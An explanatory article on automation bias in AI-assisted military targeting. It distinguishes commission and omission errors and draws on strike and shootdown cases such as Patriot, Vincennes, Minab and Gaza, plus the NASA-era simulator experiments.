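# Errors of commission and omission in machine-aided targeting

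## What are errors of commission and omission in targeting?

Armed forces use software to search drone video, satellite images and other intelligence for possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack them. That person makes an error of commission by acting on something the software marked wrongly, and an error of omission by overlooking something because the software did not mark it. Psychologists studying cockpit automation in the 1990s gave the two terms their technical meaning, and writers on military AI have since borrowed them.

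Two invented cases show how the errors differ. In the first, a drone films a farm truck carrying irrigation pipes along a dirt road, and the targeting software labels the truck a rocket launcher. The officer who reviews the image could check footage from an hour earlier, which shows two men loading the pipes at a barn. The officer approves the strike without opening the footage, and the driver dies.

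On another day the software correctly labels a vehicle as a rocket launcher. The officer compares the vehicle with older images, agrees with the label, and approves the strike. Four people are sitting in the shade of a wall a few metres away. They are visible in the video, but the software, which usually marks people as well as vehicles, has not drawn a box around them, and the officer does not notice them. The strike destroys the launcher and kills all four people.

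The officer in the truck case made an error of commission, and the officer in the launcher case made an error of omission. The launcher officer was more careful, at least about the vehicle, but checking the label further would not have helped the people by the wall.

Such errors predate the software. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, analysed more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They treat misidentified targets and undetected civilians as separate errors. Software adds a new way for each error to occur as information about a target passes from a sensor to a weapon.

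### From sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, is a convenient example because its makers and users have described it in some detail. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

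The process starts with data from drones, satellites, radars and equipment that intercepts signals. In 2024 the US command responsible for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources for its version of Maven. An analyst quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) calls Maven "essentially an overlay" that fuses all this material. Computer-vision models search the images for the kinds of objects they were trained to recognise, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each one they detect.

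That box is a cue, which is any machine output that marks, classifies or recommends something. A cue that marks an object or a person is a flag. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. If the object seems worth attacking, it becomes a nomination, meaning a possible target that a person or software puts forward for human approval. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, outlines a system that gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilian buildings nearby.

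The next step is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person examines the nomination before anyone uses force. In practice, several people share the work. Defense One (2026) lists a "weaponeer", who matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer, who tells the commander the consequences of various strikes. Planners and operations staff then turn the result into orders for air units. US policy still requires humans to select every target. On the Maven screen, a user can compare aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects through the same sensors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* gives the military's names for the steps in the whole sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

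Very few human steps may remain after a target is approved. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, cites conversations with Maven's main contractor in reporting that a person can approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

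Software of this kind is a decision support system, which analyses data and proposes targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets on its own. The difference matters for regulation because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support systems. They attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that such systems preserve human judgment. They think this presumption is flawed because the software shapes the choice before the person makes it. An officer who receives a ranked list of ten targets can weigh those ten carefully without considering anything the list leaves out.

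### Automation bias and its two errors

The technical terms come from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who worked together on NASA-funded experiments. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, reproduces the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automation bias is the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut, so automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself.

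*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of this research, defines both errors. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not detect it.

The definition of commission covers both an officer who never opens the earlier footage of the truck and one who opens it, watches the men load the pipes, and trusts the label anyway. Getting the first officer to look would prevent the strike, but the second has already looked and gives the machine too much weight.

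Shorter versions of the definition tend to omit the clause about other information. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, say that a commission error occurs when a human follows incorrect directions from the automation. By that definition, an officer who follows a false label commits the error even with no means of checking it. Skitka's definition places the fault in neglecting other evidence. It is better for judging reviewers because, under it, they are at fault only for failing to do what they could have done.

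Both errors come from habits that are usually sound. Compliance is acting when the machine gives a cue. With accurate software, this helps people find real launchers, but it leads to a commission error when the cue is false and the person neglects the evidence against it. Reliance is assuming that all is well when the machine gives no cue. This saves hours of staring at empty fields if the software is accurate, but it leads to an omission error when the machine fails to mark something the person could have found. A cue can also draw attention away from unmarked things around it, an effect known as attentional narrowing. This may be why the officer missed the people by the wall when the launcher had a box around it.

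Complacency is closely related to automation bias and easily confused with it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both. They found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. So complacency concerns how closely someone watches the machine, while automation bias concerns what they substitute for their own judgment. A complacent officer makes no error if the software happens to make no mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey nevertheless conclude that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both. The overlap is easiest to see in omission errors.

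### Four combinations of cue and failure

So far the software has mostly looked for things to attack, but it can also look for people and places to spare. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a tool from Palantir, which builds Maven's software, that searches for schools, hospitals and housing within a chosen radius of a proposed target. The data sets it searches always include the US No Strike List, a register of protected civilian sites around the world. Another Palantir application displays AI detections of civilians, which the user can confirm or reject.

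Whatever a detector looks for, it can raise a false alarm, which is a cue for something that is not there, or it can produce a miss, which is a failure to cue something that is there. A clinic that closed years ago but is still on a no-strike list would produce a false alarm, and a school too new to be on the list would produce a miss. The two kinds of search and two kinds of failure give four combinations.

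| The machine looks for | False alarm, and the person follows the cue (commission) | Miss, and the person overlooks the thing too (omission) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Fires wrongly: the farm truck | Leaves a real target unengaged |
| People to spare | Holds fire wrongly | Fires on civilians: the people by the wall |

The column headings rest on the assumption that the person had other evidence and neglected it. Without that assumption, the table shows what the machine got wrong and what happened next, but it does not show that the person made an error.

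Wrongful firing appears once in each column, and so does wrongful restraint, so the terms describe a person's relation to the cue, not whether anyone fired a weapon. "Commission" and "omission" also have a moral sense, which contrasts doing harm with letting it happen. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites consistent findings that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. It would be a mistake to extend that leniency to omission errors in targeting just because they share the name. The officer in the launcher case made an omission error by not looking at the wall, but also ordered an attack that killed four people. Conversely, an officer who holds fire because of a false "civilian" cue makes a commission error.

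A single strike can belong in two cells. If the software in the truck case was also supposed to mark civilians, it raised a false alarm about the launcher and missed the driver, and the officer may have made an error about each.

It also matters what the software is designed to detect. If the software in the launcher case detects only vehicles, the absence of boxes around the wall is no evidence about whether people are there, and an officer who takes it as a sign that the place is clear has misunderstood the tool. If the software does detect people, the absence of a box is some evidence that nobody is there, although in this case it is misleading. Both count as misses, since people were present and there was no cue for them, but the officer's assumption is much less reasonable with the vehicle detector.

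Deciding whether a cue was false can take some care. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that they were farm labourers on their way home, and the US military rejected his claim of harm. If the men were civilians, the cue as Shabibi describes it was still true, because the software detected a vehicle and there was one. The mistake lay in a human inference from "vehicle" to "threat". Had the software classified the vehicle as hostile, the cue itself would have been false, as with the invented farm truck.

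The table does not cover algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects a correct cue. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), a study of forecasting that found people often prefer a human forecaster to a statistical algorithm, even after watching the algorithm do better. People also lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In targeting, aversion can lead to wrongful firing as readily as automation bias can. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the USS Vincennes as an example. In 1988 the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. They also argue that aversion is not simply the reverse of automation bias, since a person cannot have both at once but can have neither and give the machine the weight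 it deserves.

### When is a miss the reviewer's error?

After a strike like the one on the launcher, it is tempting to say that the officer should have seen the people. Sometimes that is right. The failure is a human omission error if three conditions hold:

1. The machine gave no cue.
2. Other evidence of the thing was available to the person.
3. A person working without the machine would probably have found it.

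Skitka's definition states only part of this, and the rest comes from the design of the experiment. Participants monitored a simulated flight display, some with an automated aid that announced events and some without one. The aid failed to announce certain events, but the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate, and participants knew this. Because both groups faced identical events, Skitka could compare how many each group missed. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants failed to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than in a control condition with no software.

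The launcher case as told meets the first two conditions, because the video showed the people and the software had not marked them. Whether it meets the third depends on how visible they were. If they sat in plain view for a minute, an analyst working without the software would probably have seen them, and the missing mark helps explain why this officer did not. But an unaided analyst would probably also have missed them if they appeared as a few grey pixels for half a second. In that case, the software's error did not change what the officer noticed, and automation bias does not explain the officer's mistake.

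The third condition is harder to apply to a single strike than to an experiment, because nobody can repeat the strike with the software removed. At best, an investigator can show the raw footage to analysts who don't know the outcome and count how many find the people. This gives only a probability, which will overstate how well an unaided analyst would have done if the viewers have more time than the officer had.

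The second condition is the most useful for separating the reviewer's failures from everyone else's. If the four people were indoors, where no camera could see them, and no report or database available to the officer mentioned them, the officer would have nothing to overlook. Greater vigilance at the screen could not save them, which limits what human review can achieve. The failure would belong to the whole system, including whoever decided where the sensors would look and for how long, which data the software would search, and how much evidence a strike would require that a building was empty.

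## How have the two errors appeared in real strikes and shootdowns?

Air strikes were killing families indoors, out of sight of any camera, long before targeting software was common. Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan separate such deaths from attacks on wrongly identified targets. Khan had earlier reported on the same US military files for the New York Times in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), which found that the military attributed only about 4% of its cases to misidentification. At the sites Khan visited where strikes had killed civilians, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Failures to detect civilians accounted for a larger share, both in the files and at the sites.

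These figures can serve as a rough baseline from before AI, since Shabibi dates the arrival of Maven's software in Iraq and Syria to December 2017, near the end of the period. The baseline is rough because Khan's sites were not a random sample and one strike can involve both failures. Human analysts made the mistakes in the files. They mistook rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters, and they recorded "no civilian presence" where families were sleeping through the day during Ramadan. So a misidentified target or an unseen family is not by itself evidence of automation bias, even if software had some part in the strike.

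### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented commission errors come from air defence. Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

In both shootdowns the system had misclassified a friendly aircraft. How much that matters depends on the crew's operating mode. Kahn and colleagues describe a manual mode, in which the operator identifies a radar track from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies the track and ranks the threats, and the operator only decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless somebody stops it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was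 in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track.

According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), investigators found that the crews complied with the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. They had learned to comply. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, critics said the training consisted of rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

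The evidence supports commission, but it is less clear how serious the operators' error was. Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following a cue without consulting evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias as following the cue despite knowing of that evidence. They offer the Patriot crews as an example of the harm automation bias can do. Knowing that the display was sometimes wrong gave the crews a good reason to check the track, but it is different from knowing that this particular track was a friendly aircraft, so failing to check would be the weak form.

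The Army's guidance warned that operators would have very little time when the system classified a track as a ballistic missile. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that an error made under an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias, and the same reasoning should apply to a crew with only seconds to decide. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and machine failures, including protocols, displays and software that did not suit the mission.

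### Iran Air 655

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job as Patriot, but the Navy trained its crews to favor their own judgment. Several sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode.

In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, even though the ship's own system correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

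Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin read the shootdown as algorithm aversion, which assumes that the crew rejected the identification. In the slightly different account by Kahn and colleagues, the crew did not seem to recognise the information, and a person cannot reject advice without first taking it in. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. A crew under that pressure could misread a screen without having any view about whether to trust it.

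The record does not show whether the crew rejected the identification or never took it in. Either way, they did not make a commission or omission error in the sense used here, because the machine gave a correct cue.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery defending the area did not fire. The US General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

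The cause was an error in the system's clock. Patriot counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. The number 0.1 has no exact form in binary, so the computer stored a version cut off after 24 bits. This made each tick wrong by roughly 0.000000095 seconds. After the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about a third of a second.

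Patriot used the time to predict where a missile should appear on the radar's next scan, then searched only a limited zone around that point. For a target as fast as a Scud, an error of a third of a second shifted the zone by 687 metres. The radar scanned the wrong place and found nothing, so the system did not track the missile.

The crew could not have seen the Scud in time to intercept it. Their picture of the sky came from the same radar and computer that missed it, they had no second instrument that showed it, and by the time they could have seen it with their own eyes it would have been too late. The machine's miss had terrible results, but it does not meet the test for a human omission error.

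Israeli forces had told the Americans about the clock drift two weeks before the attack. On 21 February the Army warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The people who had those reports bear more responsibility than the crew at the console.

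Software can also hide a threat through deliberate filtering. Aegis has a setting called Drop-Track, which removes tracks from the user's display if they match set criteria for clutter such as weather. If a real aircraft ever matched those criteria, a sailor who had only that display would not see it, just as the crew at Dhahran did not see the incoming missile.

### Barisha, 2019

During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, most American surveillance was pointing at his compound. Maven's software picked out a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. An attack on the vehicle killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat, said he and the two men, who were his friends, were driving home from work at an olive press.

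The detection of a vehicle was correct, but if the men were civilians, it is unclear whether a person or the software wrongly classed it as hostile. Shabibi describes Maven as a tool for recognising enemy personnel and vehicles, which could mean that the cue carried a label such as "enemy" or that it only marked a vehicle.

If the software only marked a vehicle, the ground commander who called in the attack decided that it was hostile, perhaps because it was moving at night close to a raid. That would be ordinary misidentification, of the kind that Khan found in the older files. If the software labelled the vehicle as an enemy one, the strike may have been a commission error, but only if the commander also neglected evidence to the contrary. Published accounts do not cover how long anyone watched the car or what else the sensors had recorded about it. The Pentagon opened a second review of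 the strike after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If the software had missed the car, the three men would probably have got home. A more sensitive detector finds more objects for people to interpret, and they will misinterpret some of them even if every detection is correct.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account of how it happened is in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which relays what officials told Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review.

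US databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Personnel entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The false label came from the databases, so AI did not select the school on its own, but Maven passed the label on with its recommendation.

Plenty of evidence showed that the label was out of date. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and was walled off from the neighbouring base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst had also noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people planning the strike.

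How we judge the planners depends partly on which of this evidence they could have used. They could have checked Google Maps, but they could not have been expected to read notes that were not in their system.

The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, relied too heavily on Maven. Work on target lists that once took hours now took minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member of any such team in the Defense Department reviewed the site before launch. The pace of the opening attack also left less time for further confirmation. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of targets struck in the first month at 13,000. Former officials cited in the article think that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind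 them may have been unable to keep up.

If the account is right, a planner who accepted the recommendation without looking at a current map or image made a commission error. The review also describes a mistake that looks more like omission. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions in the intelligence, so they could have taken the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound. According to Torpey, it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir added such a function after the strike, which suggests that in February the lack of a warning was no evidence that a record was current.

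Whether this counts as a full omission error depends on whether planners would have found the school without Maven. They would have worked from the same faulty database, but with hours instead of minutes. They might have found the school, but nothing published so far shows that they would have.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both claims could be true even if users made a serious error, since people can trust a tool to do something it wasn't designed to do. UN investigators held the United States responsible, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime because the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

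The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

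### Target lists and civilian estimates in Gaza

The claims about Israel's use of AI in Gaza come mostly from anonymous officers, and the military disputes them. In *Lavender* (2024), the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong about roughly one name in ten.

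The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Commentators often cite Lavender as a case of automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had too little time to verify a name, or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system. This seems right if commanders set the pace. An analyst required to spend only 20 seconds on a name was carrying out a policy, and calling the result a bias would shift blame from the commanders to the analyst. But an analyst who could have taken an hour and chose to take 20 seconds made a commission error if the name was wrong and the file would have shown it. The two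 sides disagree about who set the pace, so the public record is not enough to establish which description fits.

Abraham's sources also described how software estimated the number of civilians in a house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. A house with ten residents, in an area where half the people had gone, would be counted as having five. The sources said that the army no longer watched individual houses to check the result, as it had in earlier operations. The military answered that it uses a variety of methods and intelligence to assess the harm expected from a strike, and that it aims for the most accurate assessment possible.

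A formula like this can be right on average but badly wrong about a particular house. If 95% of the people leave an area of 20 houses with ten residents each, ten people remain, and the formula estimates half a person per house, which a display might round down to zero. But the people who stay may not be spread evenly. Khan found that families in Iraq and Syria sometimes gathered in a single house for protection when the fighting grew worse. If all ten people are in one house, the estimate is slightly too high for the 19 empty houses and far too low for the occupied one.

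### Is trusting "no civilians expected" commission or omission?

Suppose an officer's screen shows a house, a target and the line "no civilians expected". The officer could open footage from the previous evening that shows children going into the house, but approves the strike without watching it, and a family of seven dies.

Under a strict reading of the definitions, this is a commission error. The line is a cue because it is a machine output that classifies the house as free of civilians. It was false, and the officer followed it without checking it against other evidence.

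Yet it also looks like an omission error, because the officer overlooked people the machine had not marked. If the designers changed the display to print nothing when the software detects nobody, the officer would be relying on a blank space instead of a line of text, but the software, the family and the officer's reasoning would all stay the same. It would be odd if deleting three words turned a commission error into an omission error.

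Whether trusting the line "no civilians expected" is an error of commission or omission seems to depend on how the software produced it. If the line only means that a detector searched the video and drew no boxes, trusting it is an omission error, even though the screen shows a written statement.

An estimate of the kind Abraham describes, by contrast, is a claim about the house based on particular inputs, here a list of residents and an evacuation rate. It can be false even if no sensor has ever observed the building. An officer can ask how old the list is or where the evacuation rate came from. An officer who trusts such an estimate over contrary footage makes a commission error. The same officer may also make an omission error by failing to notice people who are visible in live video but have no box around them.

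If investigators classify every strike of this kind as an error of commission because a false number appeared on a screen, their records will understate how often civilians die because nobody looked for them. It would be better to record the false estimate and the unseen people separately. If the officer had no other evidence and no way to question the number, neither label fits, and the responsibility lies with whoever approved the formula.

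### What the Somalia figures can show

Single cases cannot show whether software has made strikes more or less dangerous to civilians overall. The closest thing to a test is an analysis of American strikes in Somalia by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm. Shabibi published it with The Intercept in November 2026. It compares the two years before Maven arrived at Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017 with the two years after, using Airwars' records of strikes attributed to US forces. The figures here are taken secondhand from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

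| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher number of deaths per strike, which rose mainly because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. The average number of deaths in those harmful strikes hardly changed, staying between two and three in both periods.

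These counts are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the group's running tally, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in reports that it graded as fair or US forces confirmed. The new analysis counts at least 104 in four years alone, which suggests that it also includes reports with weaker support. The US military has admitted to five deaths. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* adds that other countries also carry out strikes in Somalia, so a count with broad inclusion criteria could wrongly attribute some of their strikes to the United States.

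Even exact counts would not establish the cause, because American policy was changing at the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. This lifted rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The new rules came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes some strikes under the looser standard. Under such a standard, civilian deaths can rise because commanders accept more risk, even if no one makes an error about a machine's output.

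There is also little information about the software itself. The earliest Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites by way of The Intercept. These figures may not have applied in Somalia, because the developers had gathered much of their training footage there. They also do not separate false alarms from misses, so they do not show whether the software was more likely to lead users into errors of commission or omission.

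The Intercept's article claims only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a weaker claim than its headline might suggest. It concedes that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Palantir maintains that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures do not support that claim, but they do not refute it either, because nobody knows what the toll would have been under the same rules without the software.

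To attribute the deaths to one error or the other, investigators would need to know for each strike what the software displayed, what other evidence the reviewers had, and whether the victims were the intended target or people nobody had noticed. Less of this information is becoming public. US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, and by 3 December 2026 it had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia for the year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*).

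## How often did people make each error in the first experiments?

In the 1990s, Skitka and Mosier worked with Mark Burdick of NASA to count both types of error in a series of experiments with a simple flight simulator.

In the experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid, 80 students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times. For half the students, the aid announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong directive on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, could fail in both ways.

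| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | (no directives) |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, and students without it missed 3%. A miss meant pressing no button, since Skitka counted even a wrong button as a sign that the student had noticed something.

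Skitka's text gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six means 59%, the figure other writers usually cite. The 65% may be a mistake, because 3.92 wrong directives out of six also comes to 65%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covered the published version of the experiment, gives error rates of 65% for false prompts and 41% for missing ones.

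Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong directives, and nearly a quarter followed all six. On average, these students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they said so afterwards, and some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

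The aid helped overall. Students who had it gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events it handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. This comparison counts every event equally, and the balance would look very different if each of the 12 failures involved a family in a building. The aided students steered no better than the unaided group and found the work just as hard, so effort spent on flying does not seem to explain why they missed events.

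### Why only omission errors have a baseline

The unaided group's 0.18 misses are a baseline for omission errors, so the difference between 0.18 and 2.44 measures how having the aid affected people's noticing. Commission errors have no such baseline, because a student with no aid has no directive to follow. The 3.92 commission errors may therefore include some slips that had little to do with trusting a machine.

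For the same reason, the 65% and 41% rates do not show that people are more prone to commission errors than to omission errors. The two rates come from different events, and each depends on details such as how obvious a red gauge is to someone busy with a joystick.

The error rate of unaided people on the same problem provides a partial baseline. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed faults, and a fourth group of 14 had no aid. The first time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed it, while 13 of the 14 without it diagnosed the same fault correctly. A baseline of 14 people and one fault is imprecise, but the gap is too large for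 the difficulty of the fault to explain.

### Training, reminders and a second person

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt that adding a second person would prevent these errors. People often work harder around others, but they also slack off when they share a task. In one experiment, people trying to spot brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

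Skitka tested the remedy on 144 students, who flew the simulator as 48 pairs and 48 individuals, all with the aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

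The crews made an average of 3.25 commission errors and 1.85 omission errors, out of six chances for each. Teaching them about the two errors lowered commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions. Crews who were ordered to verify but not taught about the errors averaged 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Neither the second person nor the on-screen reminder significantly changed the number of commission errors, and nothing significantly changed the number of omission errors.

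It makes sense that the lesson would help more with commission errors. When a directive appears, people have a cue to check it, and the lesson gives them a reason to. To avoid omission errors, they have to keep checking without a cue while also flying the plane. Still, the experiment does not quite establish that training affects the two errors differently. One error can fall significantly while the other shows no significant change even if the true effects are similar, and Skitka did not compare the effects directly. Omission errors also started lower, so they had less room to fall.

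In the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe teams and solo performers as "equally likely" to make both errors, but 96 crews are too few to show that. Omission errors varied a lot from crew to crew, with a standard deviation of 1.81. With 48 crews of each kind, the margin of error on the difference between pairs and individuals is about 0.7 errors. If a second person had prevented half an omission error per crew, which is more than a quarter of the average, the experiment would probably not have detected it. The margin is wider for the training groups, which had only 32 crews each.

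The result does count against a very large benefit. Suppose that two people watch independently and each misses one event in three. Both will miss the same event only one time in nine, so pairs should make about 1.3 fewer omission errors than individuals. A difference of that size would probably have shown up. The paired students do not seem to have been independent checks on each other, perhaps because both were getting announcements from the same aid and both had other work. A second person might do better if their only task were to search the display, or if they could not see the aid's announcements.

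### Did they look at the gauges?

A student who follows a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and given the aid more weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with three written scenarios, in which students did not have to check the gauges themselves. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was fine and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. The other scenarios, with 130 more students, concerned a car and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating.

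On average, participants favoured the computer and the gauges about equally. If people discounted other evidence when a computer contradicted it, they would have favoured the computer even here. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the averages for the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. In the plane scenario, the students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people don't look at the other evidence, and found this encouraging because designers can make that evidence harder to miss.

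This conclusion seems premature, because an average near zero can come from people who lean strongly in opposite directions. In the plane scenario, the students did fall into two clusters, one favouring the computer and the other the gauges. Weighing two sentences on a page is also much easier than weighing two instruments in flight.

Manzey and colleagues had more direct evidence, because their simulator logged clicks and hid each reading until the student clicked on it. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed, but the other 11 had. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who accepted it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

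In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow was in fact much lower.
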